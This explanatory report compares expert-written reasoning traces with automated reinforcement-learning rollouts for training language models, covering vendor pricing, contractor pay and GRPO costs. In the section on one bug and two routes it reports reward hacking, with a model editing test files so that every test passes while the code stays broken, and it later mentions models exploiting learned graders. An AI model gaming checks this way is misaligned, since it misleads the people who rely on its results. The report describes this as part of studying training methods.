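# Human Data and Automated Rollouts in Training Frontier AI Models

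## How language models learn from human and machine-made data

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models. Developers train the models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of existing text, which gives it most of its knowledge. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions, work through problems and carry out tasks on a computer.

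Post-training data comes from two main sources. One is human data, which is anything that laboratories pay people to produce for training, including worked solutions, judgements about which answer is better, tasks, scoring guides and checks. The other is the model's own attempts at tasks, which software scores. Laboratories use both but seldom publish the proportions. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, lists crawled web pages, material from partners, users' conversations with ChatGPT, synthetic data (text that models wrote) and data that "experienced professionals" created to represent real office work. It puts the total text above 10 trillion tokens but gives no figure for any single source.

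### The stages and what goes into them

Pretraining uses most of the computing power. The model predicts each next token of a passage, and an optimiser adjusts its parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the correct token slightly more probable. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest of which was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Developers pay people to write very little pretraining text. Most of the human-written text was written for other reasons and collected by crawlers. Models also write a good deal of pretraining text, and the K2 Team generated roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for this purpose. Developers may also include model-written text unintentionally. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, pretrained its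 V3 model on plain web pages and e-books, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of those pages contained large numbers of answers from OpenAI's models.

In the next step, called mid-training, the K2 Team continued with the same objective on another 1.9 trillion tokens, chosen more carefully. The team also increased the amount of text the model can take in at once to 512,000 tokens and added records of software agents at work to the training data.

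Supervised fine-tuning keeps the prediction objective and changes the text. Each item pairs a prompt $x$ with an example answer $y$, and training lowers

$$-\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

which adds up how improbable the model found each token of the answer. The model learns to reproduce the example token by token, detours and mistakes included. The answer may be a bare result, or it may contain a reasoning trace: the step-by-step record of how a person or a model worked the problem through. Contractors once wrote such examples by hand. For DeepSeek-R1, a model built on V3, the developers assembled about 800,000 examples, and some 600,000 of these were reasoning samples that a partly trained version of the model had produced itself. The developers drew several attempts per prompt and kept the correct ones. Where a different and usually stronger model writes the examples,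 practitioners speak of distillation.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer supplies a task rather than an answer. A task is a prompt that sets an objective, together with a way to score the result. The model produces a rollout, one complete attempt from the prompt to the final answer or action, and a grader scores it. The training algorithm then makes higher-scoring rollouts more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. A grader can be a program that compares the last line of a maths solution with the known answer, or a test suite that runs the model's code. For an essay or a business plan, which has no single correct answer, a second model can mark the work against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Tasks that require action also need an environment, the software in which the model acts, such as a code repository or a copy of a website.

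RL depends heavily on earlier training because it can strengthen only what the model already does occasionally. Guo and colleagues note that V3's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which enabled the model to generate plausible solutions from which RL could select the good ones. The order of the post-training stages varies. For its largest model, the K2 Team ran RL first, on separate copies of the model for five domains, then merged the copies and used supervised fine-tuning to fill the remaining gaps.

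### One bug, two routes

Suppose a date-handling software library crashes whenever someone enters 29 February. The code is in a repository, a user has reported the bug, and an AI lab wants its model to get better at fixing bugs like this.

An AI lab can pay an engineer to fix a crash in a program and write down what she thinks and why as she works. She reproduces the crash, suspects the function that parses typed dates, finds nothing wrong there, traces the fault to a table of month lengths, corrects the table and runs the tests. Her written reasoning and her fix become one example for supervised fine-tuning.

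Writing down the reasoning takes extra work, because ordinary engineering leaves no such record. The code-hosting site GitHub holds millions of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase along with the discussion around them, but they leave out most of the thinking behind the changes. The K2 Team tried to fill this gap by showing a model the finished changes from about 21 million pull requests and having it write the thoughts a developer might have had before each edit, with the code left unchanged. This yielded 14.6 million documents. Because the model could already see the fix, the reconstructed reasoning probably has fewer wrong turns than a real search, in which a developer might suspect the wrong function first. According to Guo and colleagues, solutions written by people also often omit the reflection and checking that a model would benefit from seeing.

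The other route is to turn the bug into a task and let the model try to fix it. In the K2 Team's recipe, a coding task has four parts: the repository as it stood before the fix, an instruction that explains what should change without revealing the answer, a sandbox for running the project's tests, and a verifier that grades the result. The model never sees the original fix, which is used only to check the verifier. The tests must fail on the broken code and pass once the fix is in place.

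The model then opens files, runs commands, makes edits and runs tests. When it stops, the grader returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. In one rollout the model might add a special case for 29 February and break the arithmetic for ordinary years, while in another it might find the table. If four rollouts out of sixteen succeed, the task has a pass rate of 25%, and training makes those four more likely without anyone having written out the reasoning. The K2 Team built about 64,000 validated environments in this way and used the 38,000 it rated highest for RL. DeepSeek had earlier used 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub issues, again with unit tests as the grader.

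A score of 1 means that the tests passed, but the repair may still be bad. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the test file to make every test pass and left the code unchanged. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the grader without doing what the task was meant to require. Somebody has to check the engineer's work too, but no training process pushes her towards whatever the tests miss.

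### The three jobs inside "human data"

The term "human data" covers the production of traces, tasks and graders, so it is a little misleading to treat the two routes as a choice between people and machines. Rollouts remove the need to pay an engineer to produce a trace, but a person or a machine still has to find a bug worth fixing, freeze the repository at the right moment, word the instruction, and write tests that accept good repairs and reject bad ones.

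For the date library, much of this already existed, because a user had filed the report and the project had tests. A laboratory that wants its model to do well at graduate chemistry or clinical advice has no such archive. Patel and AJ reported in mid-2025 that laboratories were recruiting people with science PhDs, through firms such as Scale AI, Mercor and Handshake, to write questions hard enough to challenge the models and rubrics for grading the answers. More than 260 physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical responses. HealthBench is an evaluation, but writing rubrics for training takes the same labour. This expert work is expensive, and it doesn't include writing traces for a model to copy.

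Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the same separation in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, a survey of more than 150 studies and system reports. For each recipe, they ask where the prompts came from, who wrote the traces and what did the verifying, and they warn that two projects with the same RL algorithm can differ on all three. Even in self-play, where models generate their own training problems, something must decide which attempts count, whether a known answer, a Python interpreter or a majority vote. In their view, self-play moves the work of curation to this step rather than removing it.

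For DeepSeek-R1's early fine-tuning data, annotators rewrote some of the model's traces in a more natural, conversational style, a second model imitated the rewrites at larger scale, and annotators checked the output. Guo and colleagues say they did this mainly for product design, since users tend to find answers more engaging when the reasoning reads like a person thinking in the first person. It is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning itself needed human authors. In the K2 coding pipeline, by contrast, models wrote the instructions, set up the sandboxes and drafted the verifiers. People contributed the original pull requests, which they had made for their own reasons.

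### From paid demonstrations to long tasks

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for the first generation of assistants. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of good answers for a fine-tuning set of some 13,000 prompts. They then ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts, four to nine outputs at a time. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. A reward model learned to predict these preferences, and OpenAI used RL to train the language model against it on 31,000 further prompts without human labels. The contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, at 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3 at 175 billion. Automated rollouts were already part of the method in 2022, but the reward model that graded them was trained to predict the preferences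 of contractors who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

The next step was to apply RL to problems with checkable answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained by large-scale RL on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Its accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more computing power for RL. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 12% for its predecessor GPT-4o. OpenAI disclosed little about the training data, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that observers thought it included step-by-step examples from people. DeepSeek disclosed more. It trained a variant called R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning, rewarding only correct final answers in the required format, and the model still improved greatly at mathematics.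 At least for problems of this sort, people no longer needed to write example solutions.

Guo and colleagues wrote that they had not applied large-scale RL extensively to software engineering because each evaluation took too long, and DeepSeek-R1 improved little on V3 in that area. Developers have since pursued such work, where tasks can take a skilled person hours or days. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model of 560 billion parameters, trained by RL in many constructed environments to which its developers added the noise of real ones. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), by mid-2026 developers were judging their flagship models mainly on long, multi-step agent tasks and much less on answering questions.

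### The question of cost

For the date library, paying people to write complex reasoning traces plausibly costs more than scaling automated rollouts. Whether this holds in general depends on which source yields more capability per dollar for each task, and on what stops a laboratory from buying more of the cheaper one.

The number of experts available and the hours each trace takes limit how many traces a laboratory can collect. Traces may also limit how good a model can get, since Guo and colleagues argue that a model that imitates people cannot easily surpass them. Rollouts require less human labour but more computing. Patel and AJ report that Alibaba's Qwen team used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of RL, but still needed a substantial amount of computing, partly because each question had to be difficult but still within the model's reach. If a model never succeeds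 at a task, its rollouts contain no successful attempts to learn from.

Longer tasks make both human data and automated rollouts more expensive. The engineer needs more days, and each rollout takes longer to finish, which slows every round of training. It is unclear whether the two costs rise at the same rate. A fair comparison must also include the cost of the rollouts' tasks and graders, which can range from almost nothing, when GitHub supplies the tests, to the price of an expert's working day. Some work has no reliable grader yet. DeepSeek had this problem with writing and similar tasks, so it returned to human annotators for training examples and limited RL on those tasks to a few hundred steps.

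## What it costs to have experts write reasoning traces

AI labs have their own data teams, but they also buy expert work from vendors, which recruit professionals as contractors, manage them and deliver finished data to the lab. Mercor, a San Francisco company that began in 2023 as a recruitment service, is among the largest. Its competitors include Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing and Handshake AI. Most of what a lab pays for a trace goes to skilled labor, which has to be repeated for each new trace.

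### From job advert to accepted trace

*揭秘Mercor*, by the Chinese journalist 周 (2026), describes a Mercor advert for a bilingual expert in Chinese law. Applicants needed an advanced law degree, native-level Mandarin and at least two years of practice in China. The job paid $70 to $80 an hour for at least 20 hours a week, and Mercor expected it to last two months. The work involved translating, adapting and checking legal material, but a lawyer Mercor hired to write reasoning traces would go through much the same process.

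Candidates for the legal job first sent a résumé, sat two interviews with an AI interviewer and then did a paid trial. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, describes Mercor's standard interview as a 20-minute video call with a voice agent that has read the candidate's résumé and asks follow-up questions. Candidates can retake it up to three times, and some roles add a written exercise. The interviews are cheap because software conducts them, but the trial costs more because Mercor also pays the candidates who fail it.

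Labs often want people who have worked at a particular kind of firm. In *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says that a bank such as Goldman Sachs has little interest in handing over data that would help a model automate its business, so labs hire former employees of such firms who know how the work is done.

Once hired, the lawyer reads the client's guidelines and joins a chat channel with the project's other contractors. She may never learn which lab the client is, because some projects use code names.

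Suppose a lawyer has to review a company purchase agreement and write a memo on its risks. The memo would leave out most of her thinking, so the trace has to record why she turned to the indemnity clause first, what made a definition look wrong, and which worries she looked into and dropped. Contractors who write traces have described producing an ideal answer and then explaining each step in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Writing the trace takes the lawyer extra hours whether she does it during the review or afterwards. She has to keep interrupting herself if she writes as she works, but if she waits, she will probably forget some false starts and tidy up others, and those may be the parts the lab most wants.

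A second expert then reviews the work. Mercor runs some projects in software called RL Studio, where writers create items and reviewers approve them, send them back for edits or discard them. A program can test code, but a reviewer of legal reasoning has to read the agreement and judge whether each step follows. The reviewer therefore needs roughly the same qualifications as the writer and earns roughly the same pay. When the reviewer approves the trace, the vendor delivers it and bills the lab for more than it paid the two experts.

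### A formula for the price

These steps fit into a simple estimate:

$$\text{price per accepted trace} = \frac{\text{hourly pay} \times (\text{working hours} + \text{review hours})}{\text{acceptance rate} \times \text{share of the price paid to experts}}$$

The top line of the formula is what the experts earn for one attempt. Working hours include time spent writing down the reasoning. Dividing by the acceptance rate adds the cost of failed attempts. If reviewers accept three traces in four, the vendor pays for four to deliver three. Dividing by the experts' share turns the vendor's labour cost into the lab's price. The rest of that price covers recruitment, screening, project managers, software and profit. The formula assumes that writers and reviewers earn the same rate and that contractors receive full pay for rejected work, which is normal when they work by the hour. Mercor also has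 projects that pay per finished item, where contractors may bear part of the loss.

An expert who spends 40 hours on a professional task at $150 an hour earns $6,000. If two-thirds of the price goes to experts, the lab pays $9,000. On the same terms, a mathematics problem that takes five minutes costs the lab $18.75. These prices exclude review, rejected work and any extra time for writing down the reasoning, which the table adds. The times and the acceptance rate are illustrative assumptions.

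| | Five-minute mathematics problem | 40-hour professional task |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | 5 minutes | 40 hours |
| Writing down the reasoning | 10 minutes | 8 hours |
| Review | 5 minutes | 8 hours |
| Experts' pay for one attempt, at $150 an hour | $50 | $8,400 |
| Price if two-thirds goes to experts | $75 | $12,600 |
| Price per accepted trace, if reviewers accept 75% | $100 | $16,800 |

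Writing and review make up most of the cost of the short problem, and the accepted trace costs more than five times as much as the five minutes of work alone. For the long task, most of the cost is the work itself, and the full price is a little under twice the price of that work. Even at $100 each, DeepSeek's 600,000 reasoning samples, which a model wrote, would have cost $60 million.

Discarding a 40-hour trace is so wasteful that a vendor will usually try to repair it. If the weakest quarter of traces go back to their writers, and each needs another 12 hours of correction and second review, the average attempt takes 59 hours instead of 56. But because no traces are discarded, the price per usable trace falls from $16,800 to about $13,300. Repair only works if the error is confined to one part of the trace, so a lawyer who misread the governing law in the first hour has to start again.

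Large orders do little to reduce any of these terms:

- **Working hours.** The thousandth agreement takes about as long to read as the first. Experts do get faster at the required format, and vendors push for speed. One retail specialist saw her target time per task fall from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. But a tighter target can lower the acceptance rate, which cancels some of the saving.
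- **Review hours.** This is the likeliest term to shrink, because models can do some of the checking. According to 周, Mercor told TIME that AI grading agreed with human reviewers 89% of the time in its APEX evaluation. Those graders compared answers with a rubric, though, and finding a bad inference in the middle of a long trace is harder.
- **Acceptance rate.** Contractors learn what reviewers want, so it should rise during a project. It can't rise above 100%, however, so going from 75% to perfect saves only a quarter of the price. New projects also bring new guidelines and new recruits.
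- **Hourly pay.** A bigger order for the same speciality means finding more people from the same small group, who can ask for more.
- **The experts' share.** A vendor with more business could live on a smaller cut, but Mercor's forecasts point the other way.

Some costs, such as writing the guidelines and building the interview software, can be spread over a large order. The vendor covers these from its third of the price, so the lab would still have to pay the experts even if these costs fell to zero.

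### What experts earn

In October 2026 recruiters were advertising particular openings at up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $120 for software engineers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) takes these rates from Bloomberg. An earlier Bloomberg report, which Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* summarises, found Surge AI offering up to $1,000 an hour to startup chief executives and venture capital partners, while Mercor's contract roles paid $20 to $185.

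Typical rates are lower and vary widely between vendors. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects listings from the vendors' public job boards. On 4 December 2026 it counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate and calculated each vendor's median rate for each field.

| Field | Lowest vendor median | Highest vendor median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) |
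| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) |
| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) |

Some of the gap comes from vendors hiring in different countries, but a gap remains among roles open to US residents. For those roles in law, medicine and finance together, Surge AI's median is $300 and Volga Partners' is $24. These vendors are presumably buying different work under the same job titles. For mathematics and science, the median across all vendors is $90 for US residents.

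The $150 in the worked example is therefore a rate for a well-paid specialist. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives a reported average of $110 an hour for Mercor in October. The bare 40-hour task costs $6,600 at that rate and $24,000 at the top rate for attorneys.

EconoTimes also cautions that listings don't show how many paid hours contractors get. Mercor's own figures suggest very few. According to 周, the company disclosed in May 2026 that it was paying contractors more than $14 million a week and that more than 30,000 were active each week. That is around $470 each, or a little over four hours' work at $110 an hour. The two figures come from different months, and the average must combine people working full weeks with people who log an hour. It still implies that most of this workforce couldn't finish a 40-hour task in a week,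 and many would need a month or more.

### Mercor's accounts

The best evidence on the vendor's cut comes from documents that Mercor showed to investors. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported in July 2026 that the company had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. Two years earlier, according to The Information, its gross revenue was $10 million. Sacra, which researches private companies, explains that gross revenue is everything customers spend before the vendor pays its contractors. It includes spending on tasks, rubrics, ratings and other expert work as well as traces.

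About two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors, according to a Chinese-language summary of the report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Two-thirds of $614 million is about $410 million, or nearly $16 million a week, which fits the weekly payments Mercor disclosed in May. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor forecasts 46% for 2027 and 56% for 2030.

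If Mercor reached those margins on the same kind of work at the same pay, traces would become more expensive. If the expert received 54% of the price, the bare 40-hour task would cost about $11,100, and at 44% it would cost about $13,600. Mercor probably hopes instead to sell products that need fewer expert hours per dollar of revenue. In July it bought Deeptune, a startup that builds RL environments (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. Those salaries exclude contractors' pay, which is a much larger cost.

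About 91% of the first-half revenue came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers, along with the newer labs Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Meta had also been a customer, but it suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March and had not resumed it by July.

Mercor gets nine-tenths of its revenue from one small group of buyers, so it is exposed if any of them leaves, a risk that The Information's reporters also point out. The buyers can turn to several rivals, and some contractors already look for projects on more than one platform. This makes it hard to believe 周, who argues that exclusive expert data gives Mercor a hold over OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor is growing, however. Sacra estimates that its gross revenue was running at $3 billion a year by the end of October, and in November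 Foody announced a $750 million funding round that valued the company at $20 billion. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and seek Chinese model developers as customers.

Mercor's forecasts for 2030 are far more speculative. The company told investors to expect almost $69 billion in revenue, less than a third of it from foundation model companies. To reach that figure, large firms in other industries would have to buy expert data on a scale that only AI labs approach today.

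### Why more money may not buy more traces

Foody says Mercor's network has more than five million experts, but the number active in a given week has been closer to 30,000. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) lists lawyers, doctors, financial consultants, cooks and osteopaths among them, so the number in any one speciality is much smaller. Each requirement in a job advert reduces it further. Many people have a law degree, but far fewer also speak native Mandarin, have practised in China for two years and have 20 free hours a week.

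If a lab orders 1,000 of the 40-hour traces on the terms in the first table, the work takes about 75,000 expert hours, including rejected attempts. For comparison, Mercor's entire weekly payroll of $14 million would buy around 127,000 hours at $110 an hour. If the vendor can find 200 suitable lawyers who each work 20 hours a week, the order takes almost 19 weeks. Doubling the pay might bring in more lawyers or persuade the same ones to work longer, but new lawyers would take too long to train. By then, the lab may have a newer model that no longer makes the mistakes the traces were meant to fix.

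Large groups of temporary experts are also hard to manage. A lab can ask a vendor for several thousand people at short notice and drop the project a few weeks later. Every new project needs its own guidelines and someone to answer questions about them. Contractors complain of contradictory instructions from managers who are recent graduates and know little about the field. If two lawyers read an unclear guideline differently, one will have work sent back even if both were careful.

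The other problem is that contractors secretly use chatbots. Vendors forbid this because the lab is paying for reasoning that a model did not produce, but tight deadlines make it tempting. The retail specialist whose target fell to three and a half hours had to write requests that a model could not answer. She switched off the software that tracked her time and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write one. Then she had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

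A lab that buys traces experts wrote with a chatbot is paying a specialist's rate for synthetic data. This could do more damage with traces than with final answers, because the lab wants the human reasoning itself, and a chatbot can write a plausible account of how a lawyer thinks. Some of Mercor's hourly projects use Insightful, a program that records working time and can take periodic screenshots. It won't detect chatbot use on a second device or while the timer is off. More careful reviewers might catch more of it, but they would raise the price by spending more hours on review and accepting fewer traces.

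### What the contractors say

Many workers describe the work as interesting and, at first, well paid. Their complaints are mostly about how unpredictable it is. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person essay from May 2026, describes a project that was supposed to provide 20 hours of work a week for two months. It provided 10 hours a week for two weeks, with constant interruptions, then ended one morning without notice, after about 20 hours of paid work instead of the expected 160 or more. Others have described waiting for new tasks to appear at any hour and rushing to claim them before they ran out.

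Pay can also fall. In November 2025 Mercor abruptly ended a project called Musen, in which contractors labelled short videos for Meta. Its chat group had once held more than 5,000 people. Contractors told Forbes they had earned $21 an hour and were then invited to a project called Nova at $16. 周, who recounts the episode, adds that a Mercor spokesperson called the reporting inaccurate and that Foody later said the company had told recruits the work was temporary. Thousands of people could do this job, which helps explain how Mercor could offer less for it. A radiologist is in a stronger position. EconoTimes mentions one who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor made in a week.

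Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds insecurity among highly qualified contractors as well. They include laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and people adding evening work to a full-time job. Many know that they are helping to automate their own professions. Katie Williams, a video editor who captioned and rated clips for Mercor, told the Wall Street Journal that she jokes about training AI to take her job. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist who lost his job in 2024, critiques AI-written news articles. He doesn't think refusing would stop anything: "I didn't invent AI and I'm not going to uninvent it," he said, as quoted in Futurism. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* (2026), a reporter who had worked for Meta compares AI to a car and people to its fuel.

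Some contractors also work some hours without pay. One television producer, afraid of losing his place on a project, turned off the time tracker while he read instructions and whenever he ran past the target time. Vendors' records omit such hours, so a lab that estimates the cost of a trace from billed time will underestimate the human work involved.

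## How automated rollouts work and what they cost

A lab that trains on rollouts pays mostly for computing power rather than experts' time. The cost depends on how many attempts the training algorithm requires at each task and how long each attempt runs.

The best-documented algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used for R1. It simplifies an older OpenAI algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will turn out. GRPO drops that network and compares several attempts at the same task with one another. Researchers still use it, for example in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). But Patel and AJ expected the largest labs to stay with private variants of PPO. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning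 from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often uses far more attempts per task than PPO, so cost estimates based on GRPO may be too high for those labs.

### One training step

Suppose the training software gives the model the broken date library eight times. The model picks each token at random, weighted by its own probabilities, so the eight rollouts soon diverge. Two of them correct the table of month lengths and pass the tests, so the grader gives each a score of 1. The other six fail and score 0.

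GRPO turns each score $r_i$ into an advantage $A_i$, which measures how much better or worse the rollout did than the rest of its group of $G$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The mean is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean (*Klear-Reasoner*, 2025). Here that is the square root of 0.1875, or 0.433. Each success therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

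The software then adjusts the model's weights to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}.$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability that the updated model gives to rollout $i$, divided by the probability under the version that produced it. The sum increases when $\rho_i$ rises for a rollout with a positive advantage or falls for one with a negative advantage. The clip function limits how much one update can gain by moving $\rho_i$ away from 1. The last term penalizes the model more as it drifts further from a reference copy of itself. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

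Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a failed attempt reproduces the crash correctly, opens the right file and then makes a bad edit, the update makes the good steps less likely along with the bad one. This error partly averages out over many rollouts, because good steps appear more often in successful ones. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a version in which a second model scored each reasoning step, which worked better than scoring only the result. DeepSeek didn't use such a model when it trained R1 on reasoning tasks, because it had seen models exploit the weaknesses of learned graders during large-scale RL.

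The size of the push depends on how many of the eight attempts succeed:

| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

*RePO* (2025) points out that when all eight rollouts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from them. The lab still pays for all eight. At a true pass rate of 25%, every rollout fails about one time in ten in a group of eight, and about one time in a hundred in a group of 16. Tasks that the model rarely solves waste far more rollouts.

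A lab also can't stockpile rollouts for long. *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of fine-tuning a small model on its own correct answers. One used answers from the starting model, and the other generated new ones as the model changed. The results were similar at first, but the model trained on new answers did much better later in training. GRPO did better still, apparently because it also makes wrong answers less likely. So labs keep generating new rollouts throughout training, and again for each new model.

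### The cost of a task

Most of the cost fits into one formula:

$$\text{cost per task} = \text{tokens per rollout} \times \text{price per token} \times \text{group size} \times \text{number of reuses}$$

The number of reuses is how many training runs, experimental ones included, use the same task.

In August 2025, Mechanize, a startup that builds RL environments, put numbers into this formula in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test made from real GitHub bugs, a model's transcript averaged about 20,000 tokens. In Mechanize's experience, the newest training tasks already took around 100,000. The research group Epoch AI had observed transcripts growing fivefold a year, so Mechanize expected them to reach half a million tokens within a year. It priced these at $15 per million tokens, xAI's price for Grok 4 output, and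 assumed 64 rollouts per group. Each rollout then costs $7.50, so the task costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 over five runs.

The figure of 64 rollouts is questionable. Erdil and colleagues say they took it from *DeepSeek-R1*, but that paper reports 16 rollouts per question. DeepSeek used 64 for its earlier, much smaller maths model. With 16 rollouts, the same task costs $120 per run and $600 over five runs.

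According to DeepSeek's accounts, R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, about 5.3 million in all. The run took 101,000 GPU-hours, which cost $202,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That is about four cents per rollout, including the weight updates. The run went through its question set 1.6 times, so each question cost about $1. These were mostly problems the model could answer in one go, such as mathematics and competition programming, and DeepSeek capped each answer at 32,768 tokens for most of the run. A software agent that spends half a million tokens exploring a repository uses more than 15 times that limit.

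### The dispute over the price of a rollout

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, has suggested that even a long rollout on a hard software task costs only $0.10 to $1. He assumes 100 to 1,000 rollouts over a task's lifetime, for a total of $10 to $1,000. Mechanize's number of rollouts is similar, at 320 (64 in each of five runs), but its cost per rollout is 7.5 to 75 times as high.

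Part of the gap comes from token counts. At $15 per million tokens, $1 buys about 67,000 tokens and ten cents buys fewer than 7,000. Greenblatt expects labs to train on many smaller tasks, and he doubts that models write out much reasoning on most of them. He accepts that the gap narrows for the hardest software tasks.

The other part comes from the price per token. Labs sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), and Greenblatt thinks API prices could easily be three times the cost of the computing. At a third of the price, Mechanize's rollout would cost $2.50. If it also used 200,000 tokens instead of 500,000, it would cost $1, the top of Greenblatt's range.

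Financial figures from 2026 suggest that he was about right on the mark-up, at least for Anthropic. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that the company's gross margin on serving its models rose from 38% to more than 70% (cited in Galileo Research, 2026). At a 70% margin, customers pay 3.3 times what the service costs. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates a lower ratio from the company's filing for its stock-market listing, with second-quarter revenue at 2.08 times the cost of computing. But Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, notes that those costs include training new models, so the mark-up on serving customers alone must be larger.

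Erdil and colleagues used the API price anyway because a chip that is generating rollouts can't serve customers at the same time, so the lab gives up what those customers would have paid. This is the right measure when demand exceeds capacity, but it overstates the cost when chips would otherwise be idle, as they regularly are because labs need enough chips for the busiest hours. Patel and AJ knew of at least one lab that used its spare serving capacity to generate synthetic data, in effect for free. Long contracts have a similar effect. Tully reports that Anthropic has signed $630 billion of computing deals and can't cancel 70% of them by value, so it pays for that capacity whether it uses it or not. Across a large training run, which uses both busy and quiet hours, the average cost of a rollout is probably well below the API price.

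### Prices and transcripts in late 2026

The $15 in Mechanize's estimate is now too low for the most capable models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that these prices followed a 20% cut in November. OpenAI charges the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

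Transcript lengths are harder to update because labs rarely publish them for their training tasks. If the fivefold annual growth continued, transcripts would have grown from 100,000 tokens in August 2025 to about 850,000 by December 2026. The table below applies the new prices to both lengths. It uses a computing cost of $12 per million tokens, which is $40 minus a 70% margin.

| Assumptions | One rollout | One run of 64 rollouts | Five runs |
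|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025: 500,000 tokens at $15 | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 |
| Late 2026, API price: 500,000 at $40 | $20 | $1,280 | $6,400 |
| Late 2026, computing cost: 500,000 at $12 | $6 | $384 | $1,920 |
| Longer transcript, API price: 850,000 at $40 | $34 | $2,176 | $10,880 |
| Longer transcript, computing cost: 850,000 at $12 | $10.20 | $653 | $3,264 |

These figures are probably too high for agents, because they price every token as output. Much of an agent's transcript consists of files and test logs that the model reads. Suppose the model writes 100,000 tokens and reads 400,000 over 100 actions. At Fable 5.2's prices, the writing costs $4 and the reading $3.20. The model also rereads the transcript so far before each action. Most of it comes from a cache, which Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to read. The transcript averages about 250,000 tokens over the rollout,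 so rereading it 100 times uses 25 million tokens and costs $5. The rollout costs a total of $12.20, before any fee for storing the cache, compared with $20 in the table.

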